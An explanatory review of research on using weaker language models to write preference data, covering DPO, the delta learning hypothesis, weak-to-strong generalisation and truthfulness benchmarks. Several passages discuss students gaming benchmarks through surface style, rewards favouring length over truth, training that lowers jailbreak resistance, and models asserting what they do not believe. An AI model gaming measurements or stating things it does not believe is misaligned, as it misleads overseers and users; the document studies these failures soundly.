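# Can Weaker Models Write the Preference Data That Makes Stronger Models More Truthful?

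## What is preference data, and what would it mean for it to teach truthfulness?

Preference data is training material for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each item consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the better one. Once a model has learned to continue text from a very large collection of writing, developers train it on these items so that it produces more answers like the better ones. In early work, people supplied the labels. Language models now supply many of them, and some of these models are less capable than the one being trained. It is not obvious that the stronger model can become more truthful this way, because the weaker models make mistakes that it might not have made.

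*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" to show how preference data can work against truth. One answer is "Canberra", and the other says the capital is Sydney, the country's largest and most iconic city. Annotators may prefer the Sydney answer because it is fuller and sounds surer. The pair records which answer they preferred, but not why. A model trained on many thousands of pairs learns whatever tends to separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which may be truth but may equally be length or confidence.

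### How a model learns from pairs

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers by raising the probability it assigns to their words. In the Australian example, SFT would train on the "Canberra" answer and discard the Sydney one, so it offers no direct way to make a fluent falsehood less likely.

Comparisons make use of both answers, and they are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The classic way to exploit them is to train a reward model, which gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects scores with choices:

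$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers score 3 and 2, the higher one has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model until its score differences fit the marks in the data. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. When people supply the marks, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

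Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. They start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best model under the drift penalty is the starting model, or reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with the probability of each answer multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, this gives the reward in terms of the model:

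$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. It therefore cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. Let $s(y)$ stand for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, so that $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is then:

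$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

An example with $\beta = 0.1$ shows what this loss does and does not require. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both changes are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. The table compares two ways training might then change the log-probabilities of "Canberra" (chosen) and the Sydney answer (rejected).

| | Change for "Canberra" | Change for Sydney | Difference × 0.1 | Loss |
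|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Outcome B | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

The true answer becomes about seven times as probable as before in outcome A and falls to 37% of its old probability in outcome B, but the loss is the same in both. DPO's objective requires a gap to open between the two answers. It doesn't require the chosen answer to become more likely, so training may lower the probability of both. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, some true and some false.

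The preference labels matter at least as much as the training algorithm. Chaduvula and colleagues ran ordinary DPO, with no information about which answers were factual, on seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, then had GPT-4o-mini score the models' responses for factual reliability. The share of responses with noticeable factual errors rose in five of the seven models, including Qwen2-7B, where it went from 18.2% to 23.8%. It fell in the other two, most clearly in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 30.2%. Some of these changes are small, and an automated judge makes errors too, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training makes models more truthful by default.

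### The jobs a weaker model can do

The student is the model being trained. A weak author is a less capable model that contributes to the student's training. The five jobs it might do, described below, require different knowledge, so a model that fails at one may still be useful at another.

| Job | What it yields for the Australian question | What the weak author has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Write the chosen answer | "Canberra" | The truth, or enough of it to beat the rejected answer |
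| Write the rejected answer | "Sydney, the largest city" | A plausible claim, and that the claim is false |
| Label a pair | A mark beside "Canberra" | Which of the two answers is better |
| Write a critique | "The largest city need not be the capital" | A real flaw in an answer |
| Check facts | A verdict on each claim in an answer | How to find evidence and read it |

Writing falsehoods is often the easiest job, but it still depends on knowing the truth. A weak model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia could offer "Canberra" as its plausible falsehood, and the pair would then favor the false answer over the true one.

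A labeller decides which of two answers is better without writing either. It needs a standard for "better", which it normally gets from people. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, train a small model on pairs that people have labelled, then use it to label new pairs. The human labels in their main experiment record which answer crowd workers found more helpful and harmless, so they reflect truthfulness only to the extent that the workers noticed it.

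*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that critique is a more tractable form of weak supervision than labelling or judging, because a critic can point out one bad step without solving the whole task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that model critics help people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invent problems, and that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise.

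Finally, a fact checker can look up what it does not remember. VeriScore, a widely used checking procedure, extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and compares each with ten web search results. The checker then relies on reading more than on knowledge of the world, and small models are less far behind at reading. But a claim can be well supported without answering the question. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) removed irrelevant claims from the count in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers.

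### Why anyone would want a weaker supervisor

One reason to have weaker models write preference data is that they cost far less to run than the best models, and less than people. The more ambitious reason is the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors. People steer today's models largely by judging what they produce, but as models improve, they produce proofs, plans and programs that their judges cannot fully check. This problem is difficult to study directly, because nobody can grade an experiment if nobody can check the answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model stands in for the system beyond human ability. The researchers have the correct answers to the tasks, so they can measure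 how well the supervision worked.

Their procedure has three steps, and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept to it. Researchers train a small model on correct labels and measure its score. They train a large model on labels that the small one produces. Then they train a second copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out what it can do under ideal supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the weakly supervised student between the other two:

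$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weakly supervised student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ideally trained student 80% and the weakly trained student 70%, PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with ideal training. Any PGR above 0 counts as weak-to-strong generalisation. PGR measures only what the underlying score measures, so a high PGR on helpfulness is not evidence of truthfulness.

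Burns and colleagues give two reasons the analogy may make weak supervision look more effective than it is, and both bear on truthfulness. First, a large model is trained on so much human writing that it may easily imitate human errors, such as popular misconceptions, but it has had little chance to learn a small model's errors. Second, its training data also includes people's correct answers to many of the test questions, so good performance may be unusually easy to bring out. Practice also lags behind the research, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

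### Truthful, honest, and what the student already knows

"More truthful" can mean two things that come apart. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, defines them as follows, together with a third property that connects them:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes that thing.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes something, that thing is true.

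A model that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, but neither property is enough alone. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital and says so is honest but wrong. If it holds that belief but answers "Canberra" because its training favoured that word, its answer is correct but dishonest. A system that never states anything counts as both truthful and honest, so *Truthful AI* also calls for systems to be informative. "Belief" is a loose term for a language model. The paper suggests ascribing to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour.

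*Truthful AI* recommends truthfulness as the standard to enforce, mainly because outsiders can check a system's statements against the world more easily than against its internal states. It also warns that if training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Checking statements is also limited because, as *Representation Engineering* (2023) observes, the usual tests detect a false answer without showing whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it and said something else.

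The difference between what a model knows and what it says is crucial for preference data. The hope behind weak supervision, according to Burns and colleagues, is that the supervisor only has to elicit what the student already knows, without teaching it anything new. For example, Rafailov and colleagues write that a good model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. A preference pair that marks the truth as better can close this gap, provided the student already knows the truth.

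The central difficulty is that the weak model writing the preference pairs may not know whether its preferred answers are correct. Suppose it correctly prefers Canberra as the capital of Australia. If the student has also learned this fact, the pair strengthens a habit of reporting what it knows. If the student hasn't, the pair trains it to assert something for which it has no basis, and over many pairs that may turn into a habit of confident guessing. Because of this risk, the factuality method FLAME uses the student's own answers as SFT targets on factual questions, as Amatya and colleagues explain. If the weak model's preferred answer is wrong, a student that knows the right answer learns to say what its supervisor believes instead, and a student that doesn't know learns the error. Inspecting the pairs doesn't reveal which of these cases applies.

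Researchers cannot easily sort the cases either. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) remark in *TruthfulQA* that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer that it might give under a different prompt. One workaround is to ask the student the same question several times and see how far its answers agree. A method called FAITH does this before training. It estimates whether the student has the relevant knowledge and whether its answer reflects it, then writes the estimate into the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced FAITH without one of its five stages, the average gain over four datasets was 0.33 points, against 1.20 in the original paper. Even in principle, agreement between answers does not necessarily show knowledge, because a model that has absorbed a popular myth will repeat it very consistently.

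### What the usual measurements measure

Papers on this subject most often cite the TruthfulQA benchmark. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions to draw out *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model gives because people often write them. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Answers are scored on whether they are literally true, and "No comment" counts as truthful. A separate score measures whether answers are informative. In the original tests, 94% of a person's answers were true, compared with 58% of the best model's, and only 21% of that model's answers were both true and informative. The benchmark became famous because larger models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern that no longer holds.

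Many papers use multiple-choice versions instead, and these have serious weaknesses. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), a post by the researcher Alex Turner, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions, because several wrong options are often paraphrases of one another. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), from the benchmark's team, introduced a version with one true and one false option per question. It also argued that older results were probably sound, since nearly all models did better on the new version, where the trick doesn't work.

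Surface features also give away many of the true answers in the new version. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple classifier on six such features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. They also cite a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answer options alone. Most of the classifier's accuracy comes from negation. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Some of this is natural, because "no" is often the right reply to a myth. But if the chosen answers in preference data are more guarded and contradict the prompt more often, a student could raise its score by learning to write that way. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset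 of 476 pairs in which the six features barely help to identify the true answer.

*HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark paper, also points to TruthfulQA reference answers that are wrong or out of date, and *Safetywashing* (2024) asks whether truthfulness benchmarks mostly track general capability. Evans, Chua and Lin concede that a TruthfulQA score depends on background knowledge as well as a "truthful orientation", and that the questions cover only a narrow part of truthfulness. The dependence on knowledge matters less for judging preference data, because comparing the same student before and after training holds most of its knowledge fixed.

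PopQA is closer to a pure test of memory. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) introduced this set of about 14,000 questions, which were made from entries in the Wikidata database and often concern obscure people and works. An answer counts as correct if an accepted name appears anywhere in it. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored about 16% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. A model that admits it doesn't know gets zero, the same as one that confidently invents an answer, and an answer that lists several candidates can pass if one of them is right. A student that learned to stop guessing would therefore become more truthful but could score lower on PopQA.

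*Gold reward* has the least to do with truth, despite its name. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed a cheap substitute for human judgement, so they defined the output of one large reward model as the true quality of an answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses a 70-billion-parameter reward model this way. The convention suits experiments on how a smaller reward model departs from a larger one, but Tao and Li use gold reward to measure how good a student's answers are. In one of their examples, the question is which vegetables offer the most health benefits. An answer that names kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage scores 6.82, while one that asks whether the user means health benefits or nutrients scores 3.25. Neither answer is false. The gap of 3.57 points reflects helpfulness, and a student could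 make the same gain without correcting any errors.

Reward models carry some information about truth. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could pick the one accurate answer out of four, a task where random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The leading models succeeded in 67% to 87% of cases.

Even scores designed to measure factuality have rewarded other qualities. Amatya and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of five published methods for making models more factual and tested all the results in the same way. Except in two cases on long answers, no method improved significantly on the original model, and two lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 25 and 18 points. The rewards had favoured length, format or brevity. One reward credits every claim supported by evidence, and 36% of the biographies written by the model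 trained with it contained well-supported claims that had nothing to do with the prompt.

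## Can a model learn from pairs in which both answers are worse than its own?

Writing the chosen answer seems the least suitable of the five jobs a weak author might do, because a student that already writes better answers should get worse by imitating the author's. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the student does get worse, but that the same answers can improve it if each is paired with an even worse answer.

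Their first experiment started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many models, scored by GPT-4. The researchers removed every answer from models ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, an older one. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a clearly stronger model, on the remaining data. SFT on the chosen answers cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

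Geng and colleagues explain this with the *delta learning hypothesis*. The delta is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer. Let $\mu(x,y)$ stand for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, however one chooses to measure it. The hypothesis is that there are naturally occurring pairs with two properties:

- The chosen answer beats the rejected one, so $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, but it is no better than what the student already writes. SFT on it therefore does harm, or at best nothing.
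- Preference training on the pair still lifts the student above $\mu(x,y_w)$.

The claim is only that such pairs exist. It leaves open which weak pairs work, and for what.

The idea is plausible because SFT and DPO treat flaws differently. SFT raises the probability of everything in the chosen answer, including its mistakes. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two answers, so whatever they share, including mistakes, largely cancels. The model therefore learns mainly from how the better answer differs from the worse one.

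Researchers isolated the effect with a simple experiment in which "quality" meant only the number of bold headings in an answer. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with exact numbers of headings, then trained the same model on those answers.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
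| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Both answers in the 3-over-2 pairs had fewer headings than the model normally produced, yet DPO on these pairs increased its heading count almost fourteenfold. The two control runs rule out a general side effect of DPO, since reversed pairs lowered the count and equal pairs barely changed it. But the resulting answer, with 81 headings, was not a good one. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading because the pairs favored more headings without showing how many were enough. If the chosen answers in a real dataset are usually a little more detailed or confident than the rejected ones, the student could similarly become too detailed or too confident.

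### From headings to general ability

In a broader test, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer the same 50,000 prompts. They then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on reversed pairs, with the 3B model's answers preferred, lowered it to 63.2. The differences are small, but they fall in the order the hypothesis predicts.

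The largest experiment replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. Tülu 3's developers took about 271,000 prompts, collected answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts and trained the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. They counted the larger model's answer as the better one without having any model judge the pairs. Generating the chosen answers this way took about 6% of the original computation.

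The student's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the original data. The lead of 0.4 means little because 63.4 is the best of five runs with different random seeds, but matching the original data is still remarkable. The recipe also raised the score of a different student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, and it worked with SimPO, an alternative to DPO.

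But Qwen 3B itself averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, so it was not really a weak author in this experiment. A stricter test paired preferred answers from Qwen 1.5B with rejected answers from Qwen 0.5B. Qwen 1.5B scored 45.8, more than 11 points below the student, and the student still improved, to 59.3.

### What happened to truthfulness

Most of the eleven benchmarks measure mathematics, coding, reasoning and instruction following. Two of them, TruthfulQA and PopQA, are relevant to whether the student makes true statements, and their results are more mixed than the average suggests.

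| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | TruthfulQA: chosen author | TruthfulQA: student | PopQA: chosen author | PopQA: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 46.8 | – | 29.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 46.5 | 52.1 | 15.4 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 50.6 | 54.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.2 | 57.7 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| The same Qwen answers, labelled by GPT-4o | mixed | 62.4 | mixed | 31.5 |
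| Original Tülu 3 data | mixed | 56.1 | mixed | 30.3 |

Two of the three "weak" models that wrote the answers scored higher on TruthfulQA than the student did before training. In the headline run, the student gained almost 11 points and finished level with Qwen 3B, so it may just have caught up with a more truthful model whose answers it trained on. The Llama run is better evidence, because the student finished 3.6 points above the model that wrote its chosen answers.

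Only the smallest pair of models, Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 0.5B, tests this question. Neither scored higher than the student on TruthfulQA, yet the student gained 5.3 points. This is puzzling because the two models scored nearly the same, 46.5 and 45.4, so their answer pairs are unlikely to have contained a strong signal about the kind of truthfulness the benchmark measures. Something else in the pairs probably raised the student's score. The student may have become better at answering questions in general. It may also have picked up the guarded, negating style common among the benchmark's true answers. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

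The gain also seems to depend on how much room the student has to improve. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes from the same family of base models as the Tülu student, but it already scored 55.1 on TruthfulQA. Training on UltraFeedback's weak pairs raised its score to 56.2, and training it to prefer its own answers to its sibling's raised it to 55.6. A half-point gain is about four questions, which is well within chance. Llama's smaller gains fit the idea that weak pairs elicit what a student already knows, and so help less when it is already answering close to its potential.

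Results on PopQA, which tests memory for obscure facts, support the same conclusion. The student gained between 0.3 and 2.1 points, except that OLMo-2-7B-SFT stayed at 23.6 while its TruthfulQA score rose from 48.6 to 56.3. One would expect little improvement on PopQA, because the models that wrote the answers knew only about half as many of these facts as the student did. It is more reassuring that the student kept its own knowledge after training on well over 100,000 of their answers.

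The biggest gain in truthfulness came from changing the labels. When GPT-4o relabelled the answers by Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, so it reversed or removed roughly one label in five. The student's TruthfulQA score rose from 57.7 to 62.4, compared with 56.1 for the original Tülu 3 data. The student's overall average fell slightly, from 63.4 to 62.9, so the paper treats the two kinds of label as roughly interchangeable, though they may not be for truthfulness. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that weak models can supply answers more safely than they can judge which answer is better.

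One of the pairs that Geng and colleagues print shows that the size rule can teach the student to prefer a confident error. The prompt asks when humans first settled "us". Qwen 3B's chosen answer gives dates for each continent under neat headings, but it places the first modern human settlement in Europe in the Levant, which is not in Europe. Qwen 1.5B's rejected answer is short and muddled. The researchers offer the pair as an example of more detail and better structure, and the chosen answer has both.

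### Why the difference between two poor teachers can point towards the truth

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a far simpler learner that sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary. A vector $\theta^*$ defines the correct boundary, and each model is also a vector. The inputs come from a bell curve that is the same in all directions, so a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. The error rate is $\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle, so it falls from 50% when $\alpha$ is 0 to zero when $\alpha$ is 1.

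Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8 with the true vector, the better teacher 0.5 and the worse teacher 0.3, which gives accuracies of 79.5%, 66.7% and 59.7%. Both teachers label the same inputs, and training pushes the student towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse one's. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. On average, each step moves the student in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$, the better teacher's vector minus the worse one's, with both scaled to length 1. The component of this direction along the true vector is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, and it depends only on the gap between the teachers' cosines. The rest of the direction comes from the teachers' errors.

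Whether the student improves depends on how the useful part compares with those errors:

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \, O > 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. $O$ is the overlap between the student's error and the difference between the teachers' errors. In the example, the useful signal is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$ and the second term is $0.8 \times O$, so the student improves if $O$ is under 0.09. The largest possible value of $O$ is about 1.09.

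The proof relies on unrelated directions being almost at right angles in a space with many dimensions. If the teachers' errors are random, the overlap in this example is typically about 0.08 with 100 dimensions and 0.008 with 10,000. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy would help a student with 80% accuracy. Language models have billions of parameters, so this condition looks easy to meet.

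But language models' errors are not random, because the models learn from much the same text. The formula shows which shared errors matter. The table uses the three cosines from the example and varies the correlation between the errors.

| Shared errors | Overlap $O$ | Does the student improve? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes |
| Both teachers' errors correlate 0.3 with the student's | −0.016 | Yes |
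| Only the better teacher's errors correlate 0.3 with the student's | 0.156 | No |

Errors that all three models share are harmless, since they cancel in the subtraction. Errors that the student shares with only the better teacher do damage, because the pair reinforces them. Suppose the student gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. If both teachers also give Sydney, their answers don't differ on this point and the pair doesn't change the student's answer. If the better teacher gives Sydney and the worse one happens to give Canberra, the pair pushes the student further towards Sydney. This is a real risk for popular misconceptions, which a slightly larger model may have learned more thoroughly than a smaller one.

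The useful signal also depends on the student's strength. With the same teachers and a student at 0.95, the signal drops to about 0.02, so even a small overlap can outweigh it.

The theorem concerns the direction of change, and the improvement it guarantees is very small. If all the errors in the example are unrelated, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 79.5% to 79.6%. Training indefinitely would lower it to about 55%, because the student would end up copying the difference between the teachers, including its errors. If the teachers make similar mistakes, as models from one family plausibly do, the student can improve more. With a correlation of 0.9 between the teachers' errors, its best attainable accuracy is about 80.4%. That is a reason to pair models from the same family, but neither the theorem nor the example explains a six-point gain in a real language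 model.

Several of the theorem's assumptions also don't fit language tasks well. It assumes that every input has one correct label, that a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, and that the teacher treated as better is in fact better on average. The loss leaves out DPO's reference model and the sigmoid that shrinks the updates as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, so training has to stop early. Geng and colleagues note that real gains level off in a way their simple model doesn't predict.

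### How large the difference should be, and when it does harm

Geng and colleagues tested how the size of the delta affects learning by forming all 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the quality of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's average score rose with the delta up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered up to roughly the student's own level and very little beyond it. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model helped more than SFT on answers from the 72B model, but the student had already undergone SFT on strong data and may have had little to gain from more.

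Training on two of the pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than it was before. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones, which its loss permits. The researchers suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour in general. When the rejected answer is weak, the student loses little by moving away from it.

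The size rule labels every pair by overall ability, so the student can also learn the larger model's weaknesses, even when the delta is large. Qwen 3B is better than Qwen 1.5B at most things, but it is easier to jailbreak, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, the 3B model averages 57.6 and the 1.5B model 71.1. Training on their pairs lowered the Tülu student's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts probably account for much of the fall. Pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B, where the larger model is more resistant, left the student at 89.2.

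Later work has tested the recipe on other tasks, with mixed results. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extended it to reasoning. One set of pairs came from weaker models, and another came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, with a program checking which answers were correct. DPO on either set improved the student by a similar amount.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, fell by 1.3 points after training on pairs from a 7B and a 3B model. Both models came from ZeroSearch, a family trained for search tasks. The researchers suspect that the two had trained on tasks of different difficulty, so the larger one was different without being better in a useful way.

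The same paper provides the most direct evidence on truth by checking the size rule against known correct answers. For around 80% of the pairs, comparing the responses with the correct answer did not show which was better, mostly because both were wrong. In the remaining pairs, the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agent tasks, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. A developer who relies on model size would therefore mark the wrong answer as better in about a third of the reasoning pairs with only one correct answer.

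*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that the gains from training on answers from a single pair of models can be very small. In one of its set-ups, students trained on single pairs improved by 0.55% on average over seven benchmarks. Mixing answers from a few pairs raised this to 0.79%, and mixing answers from more pairs raised it to 1.45%. One likely reason is that the two models in a pair also differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and the student learns those differences too, whereas fewer of them are shared across several pairs.

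### Wrong answers and borrowed differences

Geng and colleagues built on two earlier studies. The first bears more directly on truth, because every answer in its training data was wrong. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) sampled answers from Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, discarded the correct ones and trained Llama3-8B to prefer the less wrong answer in each remaining pair. For instance, if the shortest route has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. They judged a biography less wrong if passages from Wikipedia supported a larger share of its claims.

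A model can learn to give right answers from pairs in which both answers are wrong. When GPT-4o labelled the biography pairs, the proportion of biographies that counted as correct rose from 2.7% to 12.9%, although the test covered only about 62 people. In the biographies that were still wrong, the share of claims that were supported rose from 53% to 69%. Averaged over four tasks and several ways of labelling, accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points.

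However, this doesn't show that a weak model can both write the answers and label them. The answers were wrong, but the labels came from a model much stronger than the student. Even GPT-4o identified the less wrong answer only 70.9% of the time under the best method, which kept just the tenth of pairs with the widest score gaps. Llama3-8B was right 55.8% of the time with the same method, not far above chance, and Yao and colleagues did not train a student on its labels. More accurate labels brought little extra benefit over all tasks, but a clear one on biographies. That fits the effect of GPT-4o's labels in the Tülu experiment and suggests that factual tasks are unusually sensitive to the choice of labeller.

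Correct answers are also far more useful when they are available. On a task of filling blanks with the right names, Llama3-8B started at 55.5% accuracy. Training on wrong answers alone raised accuracy to 62.7% at best, while training on pairs of a right and a wrong answer raised it to 80.5%.

The second study dispenses with the weak model's answers and uses the change that training made in it. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, trained a small model with DPO and compared it with its earlier self. For any answer $y$, let $s_{\text{weak}}(y)$ be the resulting change in log-probability. They then trained a large model to change in the same way, by minimising

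$$L = \frac{1}{|y|}\big(\gamma \, s_{\text{strong}}(y) - s_{\text{weak}}(y)\big)^2$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $\gamma$ controls the strength. If training raised the small model's log-probability for an answer by 2, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 asks the large model for a rise of 4. Values below 1 thus amplify the change. The large model needs no pairs, only a set of answers on which to compare the two changes.

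The small model was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and the large one Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, where an automated judge compares answers to difficult requests, the large model's win rate rose from 39.7% to 49.6%, while ordinary DPO on the same preference data left it at 39.3%. The large model's TruthfulQA score rose from 41.0 to 47.0, although the small model had scored only 28.5 before its own preference training. Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed. As in the theorem, how well the small model performed mattered less than how preference training had changed it.

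The TruthfulQA result is not convincing because Zhu and colleagues do not report how the large model scored after ordinary DPO, or how the small model scored after its training. Without those scores, nobody can tell how much truthfulness passed from the small model to the large one. The original preferences came from UltraFeedback, which used GPT-4 scores, so they were not weak either. The researchers also say they did not consider honesty when designing the method and cannot explain why the large model amplifies the change.

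### Use in released models

Delta learning was soon used to train released models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. For the version that reasons at length before answering, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The paper cites Bakouch and colleagues, who built Hugging Face's SmolLM3, as a precedent for pairing models of different ability.

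For the 7B student, only the rejected answers came from a weaker model. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers, averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks, compared with 70.3 for a development version of the student and 35.1 for Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers still lowered the student's average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the student had already learned from better data, so imitating these answers could not improve it further. The gain from DPO was uneven, with scores in competition mathematics rising by 5 to 8 points and the score for following precise instructions falling by 4.5.

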